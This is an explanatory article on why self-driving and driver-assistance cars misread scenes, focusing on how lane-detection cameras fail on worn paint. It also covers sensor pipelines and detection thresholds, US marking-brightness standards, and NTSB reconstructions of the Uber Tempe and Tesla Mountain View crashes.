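# Edge cases that defeat perception in self-driving cars: worn lane paint, painted images of roads, and unusual rear lighting

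## How a car turns sensor data into steering and braking

Cars that steer and brake for themselves misread some road scenes that most human drivers handle. Where lane paint has worn away, the software may lose the lane or follow the wrong line. It can mistake a picture of a road, on a wall or on the back of a truck, for the road itself. At night it can miss a red traffic light among red tail lights, or mistake a motorcycle's lights for those of a car much farther away.

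All of these are failures of perception, the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a description of lanes, objects and signals. *To New Beginnings*, a 2025 survey of the field by Stratil, Fent and colleagues, places perception second in a chain of four modules. Sensing collects the data, perception interprets it, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control carries them out. Errors in one module affect the modules after it, so if perception misses an object in the lane, the car will drive into it even if planning works flawlessly.

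### What each sensor measures

A camera measures the brightness and colour of the light that reaches it from each direction. Software has to infer distance from the image. According to *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026), cameras are the main sensor for traffic lights and signs because they capture colour and fine detail. Cameras also work well for lane markings, provided the paint contrasts strongly with the road.

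Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives the distance to each point they hit. It supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, though heavy rain can interfere with it. It detects curbs, road edges and solid shapes well, but is poor at tasks that depend on colour, such as telling a red traffic light from a green one. Radar times radio waves in the same way. Its picture is coarse, but it works better than a camera in poor visibility.

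Manufacturers disagree about how many sensors a car needs. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gave its sixth-generation system 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with overlapping fields of view reaching up to 500 metres (Waymo, 2024). Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone and stopped using radar in 2021, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

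### One camera frame, followed to the brakes

The software receives each frame from the front camera as a grid of numbers. A neural network trained on labelled images processes the grid and returns a set of boxes, each with a class ("car", "pedestrian") and a confidence score. For lane markings, it usually returns a line or curve instead. The network learned to produce confidence scores on its training images, so the score is not the same as the probability that the object is there, and it can be high for a wrong detection in an unfamiliar scene.

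The software then discards any detection that scores below a threshold, so it plays no further part in the car's description of the road. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a 2026 paper from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues ran several detection models on stop signs and set any score below 0.20 to zero.

The score also has to clear the threshold in time. Vassilev and colleagues compute the stopping distance in metres as

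*s·r*/3.6 + *s*²/(250·*f*)

where *s* is the speed in kilometres per hour, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction of the road. At 48 km/h with a one-second reaction, that comes to about 26 metres on dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75) and about 51 on wet (*f* = 0.25). So a stop sign whose score first clears the threshold at 40 metres leaves enough room on a dry day and too little in the rain. In their experiments fog and low sun did the most harm to detection, and distance made things worse.

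A single frame shows where a car is but not whether it is moving. A tracker therefore matches detections from frame to frame, gives each object a consistent ID, estimates its speed, and keeps following it when detections briefly drop out. The system then predicts each object's path.

At some stage, the software combines the camera's results with those of the other sensors. One common arrangement is late fusion, in which each sensor produces its own detections and a single tracker merges them. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a race-car tracker that works this way and also corrects for detections that arrive late. When the sensors' results conflict, the outcome depends on a rule that engineers chose in advance.

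The planning software then compares the predicted paths with the car's own. If they cross, it picks a new path or a lower speed, and the control software sends a command to the electronic brakes or the steering.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how this sequence can go wrong while every sensor is working. An Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the timeline. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept changing her classification among "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and discarded her tracking history with each change. Without that history, it predicted either that she would stay still or that she would travel along the neighbouring lane like a vehicle. It did not predict a path fully across the car's own until 1.2 seconds before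 impact.

Some newer systems replace the chain of separate steps with one network that maps sensor data directly to a driving path. Stratil and colleagues list Wayve and NVIDIA among the companies taking this end-to-end approach. The network's output still determines whether the car brakes for an ambiguous shape, but engineers no longer have an explicit list of detected objects to inspect afterwards.

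### Driver assistance and automated driving systems

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard vocabulary for these cars, all of which the news tends to call self-driving. It defines six levels, from 0 to 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the system steers, brakes or does both, and a human remains responsible. According to the chart reprinted in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), "you are driving" even with your feet off the pedals.

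An automated driving system at Level 3 or above does the whole driving task. A Level 3 system works only under set conditions, and a person must take over on request. A Level 4 system also works only under set conditions, but nobody needs to take over within them. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere, but none exists. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, and Tesla's FSD is Level 2. In spring 2026, the only consumer system above Level 2 in the United States was Mercedes' Drive Pilot, which worked on certain roads in California and Nevada, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

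Automatic emergency braking (AEB) and lane keeping assist are very important for handling sudden obstacles and worn lanes. AEB brakes when it predicts a collision and the driver has not reacted enough. Lane keeping assist steers a car to keep it within its lane. SAE International leaves both out of its levels of driving automation because they step in for a moment instead of driving continuously. The human is still the driver, though, so in practice they belong with driver assistance.

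The automation level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, which limits what anyone can infer from a failure. The Uber vehicle was a Volvo with factory-fitted collision avoidance, which was off by design whenever Uber's system was being tested. The crash is therefore evidence about Uber's software but not about Volvo's.

The gap is wider between companies. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has been examining crashes in which glare, fog or dust impaired the cameras of Teslas running FSD. Jalopnik reports that in each crash the agency reviewed, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A robotaxi with lidar and radar might fail in the same fog, but that would have to be tested. A robotaxi's success also doesn't show that a camera-only system is safe when its driver is looking at a phone.

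### Why no threshold removes both kinds of error

A false positive is a report of an obstacle that isn't there, and a false negative is a failure to report a real one. In practice, no threshold prevents both errors, because the scores for real obstacles and empty road overlap. For example, a drifting plastic bag and a child half hidden by a parked van might both score 0.4. The car would brake for both at a threshold of 0.3 and for neither at 0.5. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, engineers need a better model or another sensor that separates the two sets of scores.

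*AnchorReasoning* (2026), which introduces a driving dataset, includes a small demonstration of a rule-based traffic light classifier. When the developers loosened the colour limits for yellow, the classifier found many more of the yellow lights but also began labelling large numbers of red lights as yellow.

False positives can be dangerous. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries from 2025, largely from aggressive braking, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Drivers for Zoox, another robotaxi company, described abrupt stops for debris that did not exist. On a fast road, a truck following behind could also hit the braking car.

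Because real obstacles are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its error rates are low. Suppose one in 10,000 moments of driving holds a real obstacle. A detector that catches 99% of obstacles will almost certainly report it, but if the detector also raises a false alarm in 0.1% of empty moments, it will produce about ten false alarms over the same period. Only about 9% of its alarms would then be real. Raising that share to half would require cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, and a detection threshold strict enough to do that would also miss more obstacles.

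When Uber's self-driving software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard. The NTSB records that Uber did this out of concern about false alarms. The human operator was supposed to intervene during the delay, but in Tempe the operator was looking down, and the car travelled roughly 19 metres in that second.

### Waiting for a second frame

A less drastic remedy is to require agreement over several frames. If the detector must report an obstacle in two successive frames, and its errors in the two frames are independent, the chance of a false alarm falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, while the chance of catching a real obstacle falls only from 99% to 98%. In the example above, the share of alarms that are real rises from 9% to 99%.

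At ten frames a second, a rule that requires three frames in a row delays the earliest possible alarm by 0.2 seconds. A car at 108 km/h travels 6 metres in that time. The benefit of the rule usually outweighs the delay.

But the calculation holds only if false alarms are independent from one frame to the next. Suppose one false alarm in ten has a lasting cause, such as a shadow or a reflection that stays in view. About one false alarm then passes the two-frame rule for each real obstacle, and the share of real alarms drops back to about half. Requiring five frames doesn't help, because false alarms with lasting causes pass that test too.

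Perception errors can last for many seconds. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of research perception systems on recorded drives. One system tracked a phantom object ahead of the car for 19 seconds, across 39 frames. Avoiding it would have taken no more than mild braking in any one frame, but the braking would have added up to a loss of about 26 km/h. Another system failed for about 16 seconds to detect a real vehicle in the car's own lane. Because the drives were recorded, these errors didn't affect any car's braking. Most of the errors in the study (65% to 93%) fell below its severity limits.

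When a self-driving car fails to detect an object, the length of the gap matters more than how often gaps occur. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) found this in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* by deleting detections from a simulated car's view of traffic and varying the frequency and length of the gaps separately. A tracker can bridge a short gap but drops the object after a long one. In a worked example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. Even a gap of a few frames can be dangerous at a bad moment. In a simulation described in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), the driving software Apollo briefly lost a pedestrian, planned a new path without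 accounting for her, and detected her again too late to stop.

Worn lane paint is just as faint in the next camera frame, and a wall painted with a road still shows that road, so more frames from the same camera add little. A second sensor that works on a different principle is more likely to help, because whatever misleads the camera may not mislead a laser.

### Rare scenes and scarce examples

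An edge case is a rare or unusual situation that a system's design or training data covered poorly. Ed Olson, who runs the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. Distribution shift is a broader term for a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in. The difference can be ordinary, such as snow for a model trained in Phoenix. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) even counts night driving among its rare scenarios, because 88% of recorded scenarios are in daytime.

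Estimates of how rare difficult scenes are vary by source, but Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, give a usable figure. They searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs for difficult and unusual situations. An automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers rejected about 70% of those, leaving about 0.03% of the total. A car that failed on all of the remaining miles and drove perfectly on the others would still have a success rate of 99.97% by distance. The 0.03% includes construction zones, animals, furniture on the road and many other situations, so any one kind of scene makes up only a small part of it.

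Collecting more miles of driving data is a slow way to solve edge cases. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty to the combination of rare dangerous events and enormously varied road scenes. Researchers disagree about how much targeted collection can help. Krzysztof Czarnecki's group at the University of Waterloo is assembling a large public dataset of edge cases, much of it from crowd-sourced video, and AutoTrader.ca's *Edge Cases Are the Final Frontier for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) presents this as the way to raise the technology's reliability beyond 99%. Olson thinks the collection can never be complete and that cars will need to reason about unfamiliar scenes, as a 16-year-old can after six hours of lessons. Vassilev and colleagues are more pessimistic. They know of no remedy except training on every possible road condition, which they consider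 very hard in principle, and they caution that synthetic data, the obvious substitute, can worsen performance on real roads.

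## How cameras find lane lines, and what worn paint takes away

Worn lane paint is probably the most ordinary edge case that defeats perception, because traffic and snowploughs eventually wear down every painted line. Lane keeping assist and most Level 2 systems that steer continuously depend on that paint, and nearly all of them detect it with a camera behind the windscreen.

### From pixels to a steering command

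The classic lane-detection program finds pixels that might be paint, groups them into lines, fits a curve to each line, works out the car's position between the curves, and passes a path to the steering.

Paint is usually brighter than the road around it, so the program starts by looking for abrupt changes in brightness. Along one row of the image, a lane line appears as a change from dark to light and, a few pixels later, back to dark. Older programs group these edge pixels using the Hough transform, in which each pixel votes for every straight line that could pass through it, and the program keeps the lines with the most votes. All the dashes of a broken line vote for the same line, so the program can still detect it as long as enough dashes remain.

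The program then converts pixels into positions on the road. If the road is flat, a point *d* metres ahead appears *f·h*/*d* pixels below the horizon, where *h* is the camera's height in metres and *f* is its focal length in pixels. For a camera 1.3 metres up with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 10 metres ahead is 130 pixels below the horizon, and a point 50 metres ahead is only 26 pixels below it. At 50 metres, even a newly painted line 10 centimetres wide is only 2 pixels across, and a 3-metre dash is less than 2 pixels tall.

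Next, the program fits a curve to each line:

*y* = *c*₀ + *c*₁*x* + *c*₂*x*²

Here *x* is the distance ahead and *y* is the distance to the left of the car's centre, both in metres. The first coefficient is the line's current sideways distance from the car's centre. The second is the angle between the line and the car's heading, in radians, and the third describes how sharply the line bends.

Suppose *c*₀ is 1.9 for the left line and −1.7 for the right. The lane is then 3.6 metres wide, and the car is 10 centimetres to the right of its centre. If *c*₁ is 0.01 for both lines, the car points about 0.6 degrees too far right. At 108 km/h it drifts right by 30 centimetres a second, so a car 1.8 metres wide will touch the right-hand line in under three seconds.

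To correct this, the planning software can pick a target point in the middle of the lane, say 20 metres ahead. On a straight road, that point lies 30 centimetres to the car's left. The arc that reaches it has a radius of about 670 metres, which takes only a slight turn of the wheel. The software repeats the calculation many times a second.

### Four kinds of detector

Edge-based programs have mostly fallen out of use. *Deep Learning-Based Road Lane Quality Assessment from Egocentric Dashcam Video* (Chowdhury, Yeruvasu and colleagues, 2026) lists shadows, changes in light, worn markings and anything that blocks the view as problems for them. An edge detector responds only to local changes in brightness, so the border of a shadow can produce the same signal as paint, and a badly worn line may not register at all.

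Pixel segmentation replaces the edge detector with a neural network that scores how likely each pixel is to belong to a lane line. The network learns from labelled images what lines look like in context, so it can reject many shadows that an edge detector would accept. The program still has to sort the lane pixels into separate lines. One network, LaneNet, does this by clustering. Another, SCNN, passes information along the rows and columns of the image, so that the visible parts of a line help it detect the parts that are hidden or worn.

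Row-by-row classification divides the image into, say, 50 rows of 100 cells each. For every lane line and every row, the network picks the cell that the line passes through, or a 101st option, "no line". Four lines then take about 20,000 scores, whereas segmenting a 1280 × 720 image takes more than 900,000. Because each choice can draw on the whole image, the network can place a line in a row where the paint has worn away. That helps on a worn road, but the network is inferring the line from its surroundings, and the planning software receives it in the same form as a line that was visible to the camera. The method also works poorly for lines that run nearly sideways across the image, as they do on tight bends.

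A fourth kind of network predicts a path directly instead of detecting lines, usually after training on recordings of human driving. It can steer along unmarked streets, so it may still work where the paint has worn away. But it may have learned to rely on lines where they exist, which is hard to check from the path alone. Many systems predict both lines and a path, so the two can be compared.

Neural networks made lane detection much more robust, but it still depends on contrast. If the paint and the asphalt produce the same pixel values, a detector cannot recover the line from those pixels and has to use something else in the scene.

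### How a line fades

The contrast ratio is the brightness of the marking divided by the brightness of the pavement beside it. At a ratio of 1, the two are equally bright. Some instruments instead report Weber contrast, which is the ratio minus 1, so a contrast ratio of 3 is a Weber contrast of 2.

Researchers have proposed minimum contrast ratios for cameras. *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness* (Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work and cites one recommendation of 3 to 1 and a national study in which a contrast of 2.5 or more gave reliable detection in most cases. It adds that there is no universal standard yet.

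As lane paint chips away, bare asphalt shows through, and from a distance each pixel averages the two. If a fresh white line is six times as bright as dark asphalt, the contrast ratio is 1 + 5*p* when a fraction *p* of the paint remains. The ratio is 4 with 60% of the paint left, 2.5 with 30%, 1.5 with 10%, and 1 with none. The edge of reliable detection in the national study was 2.5, so a camera could start to lose this line with 30% of its paint left.

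On pale concrete the margin is much smaller. If fresh paint is only twice as bright as the concrete, the line's contrast is below 2.5 from the start. Road agencies can add black material next to the white paint on such surfaces to give the camera a darker background.

At night, most of the light on a rural road comes from the car's own headlamps. Plain paint would scatter this light in all directions, so road crews embed tiny glass beads in the marking to send much of it back towards the vehicle. Retroreflectivity measures how bright the line appears from the vehicle for each lux of headlight that reaches it, in millicandelas per square metre per lux (mcd/m²/lx). A line with a retroreflectivity of 100, lit by 2 lux, has a brightness of 200 millicandelas per square metre. Instruments measure retroreflectivity using a standard geometry that represents a driver looking at a line 30 metres ahead.

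Beads can break or fall out while the paint still looks white in daylight, so day and night visibility are different properties. But they tend to decline together. One study in the review by Pike and colleagues found that old lines with very low retroreflectivity were also hard to see by day.

Rain and low sun can temporarily make even unworn lane lines hard for a camera to detect. Pike and colleagues cite a test by Lundkvist and Fors in which lane departure warning systems worked 99% of the time on main roads in dry conditions, by day and by night. That fell to 92% on rainy nights and to 50% when the sun was low and directly ahead. Water covers the beads and reflects light away from the car. Low sun can make the whole road surface glare, so the paint no longer stands out.

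### Missing, faint and false lines

A detector that reports nothing when a line is missing is correct, but the rest of the system may then respond dangerously. A short break matters little. American broken lines typically have 10-foot dashes and 30-foot gaps, about 3 and 9 metres. If two dashes in a row wear away, the gap grows to about 34 metres, which a car at 108 km/h covers in 1.1 seconds. But if a line stays missing for several hundred metres, no tracker can safely keep estimating its position from earlier detections.

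A faint line causes trouble well before it disappears. Its confidence score may hover around the detection threshold, so the car detects the line in some frames and misses it in others. The detector may also find the line only at close range, which makes bends hard to judge. A bend with a radius of 500 metres departs from a straight line by 3.6 metres at 60 metres ahead, but by only 40 centimetres at 20 metres. If the camera can follow the paint for only 20 metres, an error of 10 or 20 centimetres in locating it can make the bend look almost straight.

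False lines can be worse, because the detector may assign them high confidence. Road crews seal cracks with tar, leaving long dark strips that shine when the sun is low. Joints between concrete slabs run parallel to the lane. Grinding off an old marking leaves a scar that can look like a line from some angles, and a guardrail can cast a straight shadow along the road. According to Pike and colleagues, a group of car manufacturers asked the US government in 2018 for fewer parallel joints and tar lines and for protection against "ghost markings". Correctly painted lines can also mislead a car. At large intersections, the dotted lines that guide turning traffic sometimes ran so nearly straight ahead that the researchers' test cars tried to follow them.

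Lowering the confidence threshold to keep faint lines would also admit more tar seams and scars. On a recently re-marked road, the old line may even contrast with the pavement more strongly than the new one when the sun is low. A better test uses the shape of the whole lane, because two lines that converge or are suddenly 5 metres apart probably do not bound one lane. But real lanes split and merge, so applying this test strictly would also reject some genuine lines.

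The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) requires US road agencies to remove confusing old markings "as soon as practicable", until nobody could identify them as markings. This rule appears in FHWA's *Markings* (2023), the part of the national manual for road signs and markings that covers road paint. Until the old markings are removed, an agency may cover them with non-reflective tape of roughly the pavement's colour. Tape that matches the road at noon may still reflect a low sun differently, and cameras will pass it in both kinds of light.

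### What the software can fall back on

If one line disappears, the simplest fallback is for the software to assume a lane width and steer half that width away from the other line. If it assumes 3.6 metres in a lane that is 3 metres wide, the car will be 30 centimetres off centre. The risk is greater where the remaining line leaves the lane. At an exit ramp, the right-hand edge line curves away with the ramp, and a car that follows it will take the exit by mistake. Between the ramp and the main road, their edge lines form a painted wedge called a gore, which can resemble a lane. A Tesla on Autopilot steered into such a wedge in the fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California.

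Road edges offer another reference. Some networks outline the drivable surface as well as the lines, and lidar can detect a kerb or barrier without paint. But an edge marks the limit of the whole road rather than of a single lane. A wide shoulder, a row of parked cars or a bus bay shifts it sideways, and on a four-lane road it is little help in locating where the second lane ends.

The path of the vehicle ahead usually shows where the lane goes and is easy to track at night. But that vehicle also hides the markings in front of it, so in dense traffic the software may rely on its path most when the fewest markings are visible to check it against. If the lead vehicle drifts, changes lanes or takes an exit, a car following its path will do the same until other evidence contradicts it.

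Maps can supply lane positions even where all the paint has gone, but only if the car knows its own position to within a few tens of centimetres. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, more than the width of a lane. Cars therefore use their sensors to detect features such as kerbs, poles and markings, and match these against the map. Roadworks and repainting can make the map wrong, sometimes overnight. If the old line was not completely removed, it and the outdated map may both place the lane where it used to be.

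The software can bridge the shortest gaps in a lane line by keeping the last good curve and shifting it according to the car's measured movement. If the estimate of heading was off by half a degree, the error grows by about 26 centimetres a second at 108 km/h. A bend is more dangerous: if the road starts to curve with a radius of 500 metres just as the line vanishes, a car that goes straight for two seconds at the same speed ends up 3.6 metres off course, the width of a full lane.

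These substitutes are most useful when they fail for different reasons. Lidar can detect lane paint by the strength of the returning pulse, but lost beads weaken that signal too, so lidar is only a partial check on a camera. Detecting a kerb doesn't depend on paint. When the substitutes disagree, a Level 2 system can alert the driver and stop steering, although the driver may then have only a second or two to respond.

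### Which markings cameras detect best

Minnesota's transport department commissioned the study by Pike and colleagues to find out which markings suit cameras. The team, from Texas A&M University and its transportation institute, tested markings on a closed course and a highway in Texas, on a specially striped road near Moorhead, Minnesota, and at 37 sites around Minneapolis. In some tests, the team ran lane-tracking algorithms on recorded images. In Minnesota it also used an aftermarket camera unit with Mobileye's EyeQ4 system, then the most common driver-assistance sensor in new vehicles. For each line, the unit output a confidence level and the farthest point at which it could track the paint.

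Brighter lines improved detection. On the closed course, markings with higher retroreflectivity were generally easier to detect. Around Minneapolis, the unit followed lines significantly farther when they looked brighter in night-time images. At Moorhead, older stretches that had not been repainted scored only slightly below the newer ones, and MnDOT, the Minnesota transportation department, reports in its summary that the cameras adequately detected most of the markings. The study therefore mostly compares good lines with better ones and provides less evidence about lines that have almost worn away.

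At Moorhead the unit followed lines farther at night than by day. Headlamps light the glass beads strongly while the asphalt stays dark, so a well-kept line can have far more contrast at night.

Earlier studies in the team's review also found that brighter lines are easier for cameras to detect, but they differ on how much brightness is needed. Lundkvist and Fors proposed a minimum retroreflectivity of 70 on dry nights, and the European road-assessment programme EuroRAP proposed 150. In tests by Davies, a camera's detection ratings improved as retroreflectivity rose to about 400. Carlson and Poorsartep found that cameras generally identified lines of 100 or more, though not always reliably. Their best results came from lines of 50 to 225 and their worst from lines of 50 to 75. Because these ranges overlap, a line's retroreflectivity alone is not enough to predict whether a camera will find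 it.

The evidence for wider lines is weaker. On the closed course, 6-inch lines did about as well as 4-inch lines at night and worse by day, which the researchers had not expected. A wider line ought to be easier to detect, since at 50 metres in the example above a 6-inch (15 cm) line covers 3 pixels and a 4-inch (10 cm) line covers 2. Around Minneapolis, the camera followed both widths to similar distances.

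Davies found an advantage for 6-inch lines, especially at longer range, but the test used a stationary car and short panels from a supplier to the marking industry. Another study, paid for by an industry body, the American Traffic Safety Services Association, found some benefit in poor visibility. Pike and colleagues' measurements do not show a benefit, but they still recommend that Minnesota consider 6-inch lines to keep performance high across a range of conditions and throughout a marking's life. That is a reasonable precaution, since a wide line has more paint to lose.

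There is stronger evidence for longer dashes. Minnesota paints 10-foot dashes with 40-foot gaps, so paint covers 20% of the line's length. The more common 30-foot gap raises this to 25%, and on the closed course it gave better detection both day and night. On the roads around Minneapolis, a higher share of paint also significantly increased how far the camera could follow a line. The team recommends 12.5-foot dashes with 37.5-foot gaps, which also gives 25%. MnDOT notes that each dash and gap would still add up to 50 feet, so crews could make the change without resurfacing the road.

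Black paint also helped. On the Texas highway, white dashes followed by black ones did better than plain white dashes or white dashes with black borders, with or without sun glare, though glare lowered the results for every type. Around Minneapolis, white followed by black significantly raised the camera's confidence, but the team found no evidence there that one style of contrast marking was better than the others.

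None of these differences in width, dash length or contrast pattern changed how four production cars kept their lanes, though some of the cars stopped detecting poor markings. If a camera's detection confidence is already high enough, it can rise further without visibly changing the steering. Better markings are more likely to help when detection is borderline, in rain or glare or when the paint is old.

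### Measuring wear across a whole network

To repaint the worst lines first, road agencies need to know where they are. Raj, Senske and Fletcher (2025), in *Machine Vision Approach to Retroreflectivity Measurements*, tested a truck-mounted camera instrument for Florida's transport department. It measures the markings across a full lane at highway speed. On State Road 20 it recorded retroreflectivity from 100 to 800 mcd/m²/lx, all above the levels at which detection usually becomes doubtful. These were test stretches, so the results don't show how bright Florida's lines are in general.

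The instrument agreed well with handheld devices, reading about 14 to 34 units lower on average, while the mobile unit that Florida already used read about 77 to 105 units lower. Two runs of the new instrument over the same section differed by no more than 40 units, at 95% confidence. That difference is small for a line that measures 400 units, but if it were as large for a line near 50, an agency could hardly tell whether the line was acceptable or nearly worn out.

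Contrast was harder to measure than retroreflectivity. Clouds, glare and shadows changed the daytime readings so much that Raj and colleagues considered them accurate but not useful for deciding what to repaint. The same changes affect lane-keeping cameras. An agency that certifies a line's retroreflectivity still can't guarantee that its daytime contrast will stay the same.

Chowdhury and colleagues are trying a much cheaper method, which grades lines from smartphone video. They drove around South Texas with a phone on the windscreen and collected 63,839 frames with GPS positions. A ready-made segmentation network picks out the lane lines in each frame, and two formulas then grade their contrast and continuity. The contrast formula uses how sharply brightness changes in the segmented image. The continuity formula divides the total length of the detected straight segments by the number of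 edge pixels.

To check the grades, the researchers ranked 50 images by eye, from the best markings to the worst. The continuity measure's rank correlation with their order was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.61 for the contrast measure and 0.57 for the best general-purpose measure of image quality. This is promising for a method that needs so few resources, but 50 images are few, and the researchers call the test a pilot. They also report that a second network can predict the contrast grades almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.97). This shows that the network can reproduce the formula, but doesn't test whether the formula measures wear correctly.

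If the segmentation network misses a worn line, the formulas cannot grade it, so the worst lines may drop out of the survey. The continuity formula is also worse at detecting missing paint than ragged paint, because when a clean section of line disappears, both the segment length and the number of edge pixels shrink, and the ratio may hardly change. Comparing each frame with earlier footage of the same place could reveal lines that have since disappeared. All the video so far comes from daytime drives in clear or moderately cloudy weather.

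### The US minimum, set for human eyes

In 1992, Congress ordered a minimum brightness for American road markings, and FHWA issued one 30 years later. Under FHWA's *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2022), road agencies must use a method designed to keep lengthwise markings at 50 mcd/m²/lx or more in dry conditions on roads with speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) and above. FHWA recommends at least 100 mcd/m²/lx on roads with limits of 70 mph (113 km/h) and above.

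FHWA based these values on the needs of older drivers, with an average age of 62. It expects the improved markings to help driver assistance and automated driving systems too, but it did not derive the values from camera tests. The table lists them beside the figures from camera research.

| Figure | Dry retroreflectivity (mcd/m²/lx) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| FHWA, 35 mph and above | 50, required | Older human drivers |
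| FHWA, 70 mph and above | 100, recommended | Older human drivers |
| Lundkvist and Fors | 70, proposed minimum | Lane departure warning |
| Carlson and Poorsartep | 100, generally identified | Driver-assistance cameras |
| EuroRAP | 150, proposed minimum | Machine vision |
| Davies | Ratings improve up to about 400 | Driver-assistance camera |

Whether 50 is enough for a camera depends partly on the pavement, which also reflects some of the headlights' light. A line at 50 has a contrast ratio of 3.3 on pavement with a retroreflectivity of 15, which is above both proposed minimums, but a ratio of only 2 on pavement with a retroreflectivity of 25.

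In 2010 FHWA proposed a higher limit of 250 for fast two-lane roads that have only a centre line, but state agencies objected that they could not maintain it with existing technology. The industry association later asked for 175 on all roads above 35 mph. FHWA kept the lower values to avoid an undue burden on agencies. It estimated the extra cost of the rule at about $29 million a year and calculated that saving three lives a year would offset that. It couldn't estimate how many lives the rule would save, because too little is known about how bright existing markings are, particularly where and when crashes happen.

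Road agencies had until September 6, 2026, to have a maintenance method in use. *LRRB Resources for FHWA Pavement Marking Retroreflectivity Requirements* (Feyissa, 2024) gave the same date for Minnesota's local road agencies. FHWA set no date for replacing lines that fall short, and an agency can comply while some of its lines are below the minimum, as long as it takes reasonable steps to restore them. It doesn't have to measure every line with an instrument, since FHWA also accepts night-time visual inspection. The requirement carried over into the current, 11th edition of the national manual. FHWA's *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), a set of technical corrections that took effect in March, left the manual's legal requirements unchanged.

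Agencies may also exempt any road that carries fewer than 6,000 vehicles a day. A highway users' group objected that this would leave out most rural two-lane roads. Those roads often have no street lighting and no kerb, so a car that can't detect the paint has few other good ways to find its lane.

The 11th edition of the MUTCD has a new part on automated vehicles. FHWA's *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2023) brought the edition into force in January 2024 and gave states two years to adopt it as their legal standard. For agencies that want to accommodate driving automation, the new part suggests lines at least 6 inches wide, dotted lines across ramp openings, contrast markings on pale pavement, and uniform dashes and gaps. It also suggests chevrons in gores, so that these painted wedges look less like lanes, and advises against using raised markers in place of paint. Caltrans'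 *California MUTCD 2026 Edition (DRAFT)* (2024) includes the same advice on chevrons, raised markers, contrast and dashes. Agencies only have to consider these measures, and the list sets no brightness level for cameras.

The guidance may soon change slightly. NCUTCD, the committee that advises FHWA on the manual, proposes in *Dotted Edge Line Consistency Between Parts 3 and 5* (2026) to delete the suggestion about dotted lines, because another part of the manual already requires them at many ramps and the weaker wording might confuse agencies. The committee has also backed white dashes followed by black ones, the pattern that did best on the Texas highway. FHWA has adopted neither change.

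Dotted lines across exit ramps are among the best-supported markings. Pike and colleagues found that they significantly helped a vehicle hold its lane position past an exit, though similar lines at left-turn bays did not. Yet FHWA allows agencies to exempt dotted extension lines through interchanges from its minimum retroreflectivity, so an agency can let their retroreflectivity fall below 50 even on a busy motorway.

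## What production lane-keeping systems do on worn markings

### The Mountain View crash

On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X left its lane beside a worn line in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier. The driver, who died in hospital, was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system in which adaptive cruise control sets the speed and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. The NTSB used the car's stored data to reconstruct its approach to the barrier in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

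The Tesla was heading south on US Highway 101. An exit lane ran along its left side, and a painted gore separated the two lanes. The gore began 192 metres before the barrier, had no chevrons inside, and was 5.3 metres wide at the far end. The gore's right-hand line was also the left-hand line of the Tesla's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to barrier | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
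| 9.9 | 286 m | 106 km/h | The Tesla followed another car, about 26 m behind it |
| 5.9 | 171 m | 103 km/h | Autosteer turned the steering wheel 5.6 degrees left |
| 4.9 | 142 m | 102 km/h | The wheel was almost straight again |
| 3.9 | 114 m | 100 km/h | The Tesla was midway between the gore's two lines and no longer detected a car ahead |
| 1.9 | 58 m | 105 km/h | The Tesla was speeding up |
| 0 | 0 m | 114 km/h | Impact |

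The Tesla accelerated because of the steering error. The driver had set a cruising speed of 121 km/h, but the cruise control had been keeping the car below that speed to follow the car ahead. Once the Tesla was inside the gore, that car was no longer in front, so the cruise control began returning to the set speed. Neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking reacted, because Tesla had designed them to detect vehicles, not barriers.

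For the last four seconds, the Tesla drove between the gore's lines much as it would have driven in a lane. Its lane-keeping system may have misidentified the gore as a lane, although NTSB did not establish this. If the gore widened evenly, then 3.9 seconds before impact its lines were about 2.2 metres apart, and two seconds later they were 3.7 metres apart, the width of a normal lane. A check on lane shape might have rejected lines that spread so fast.

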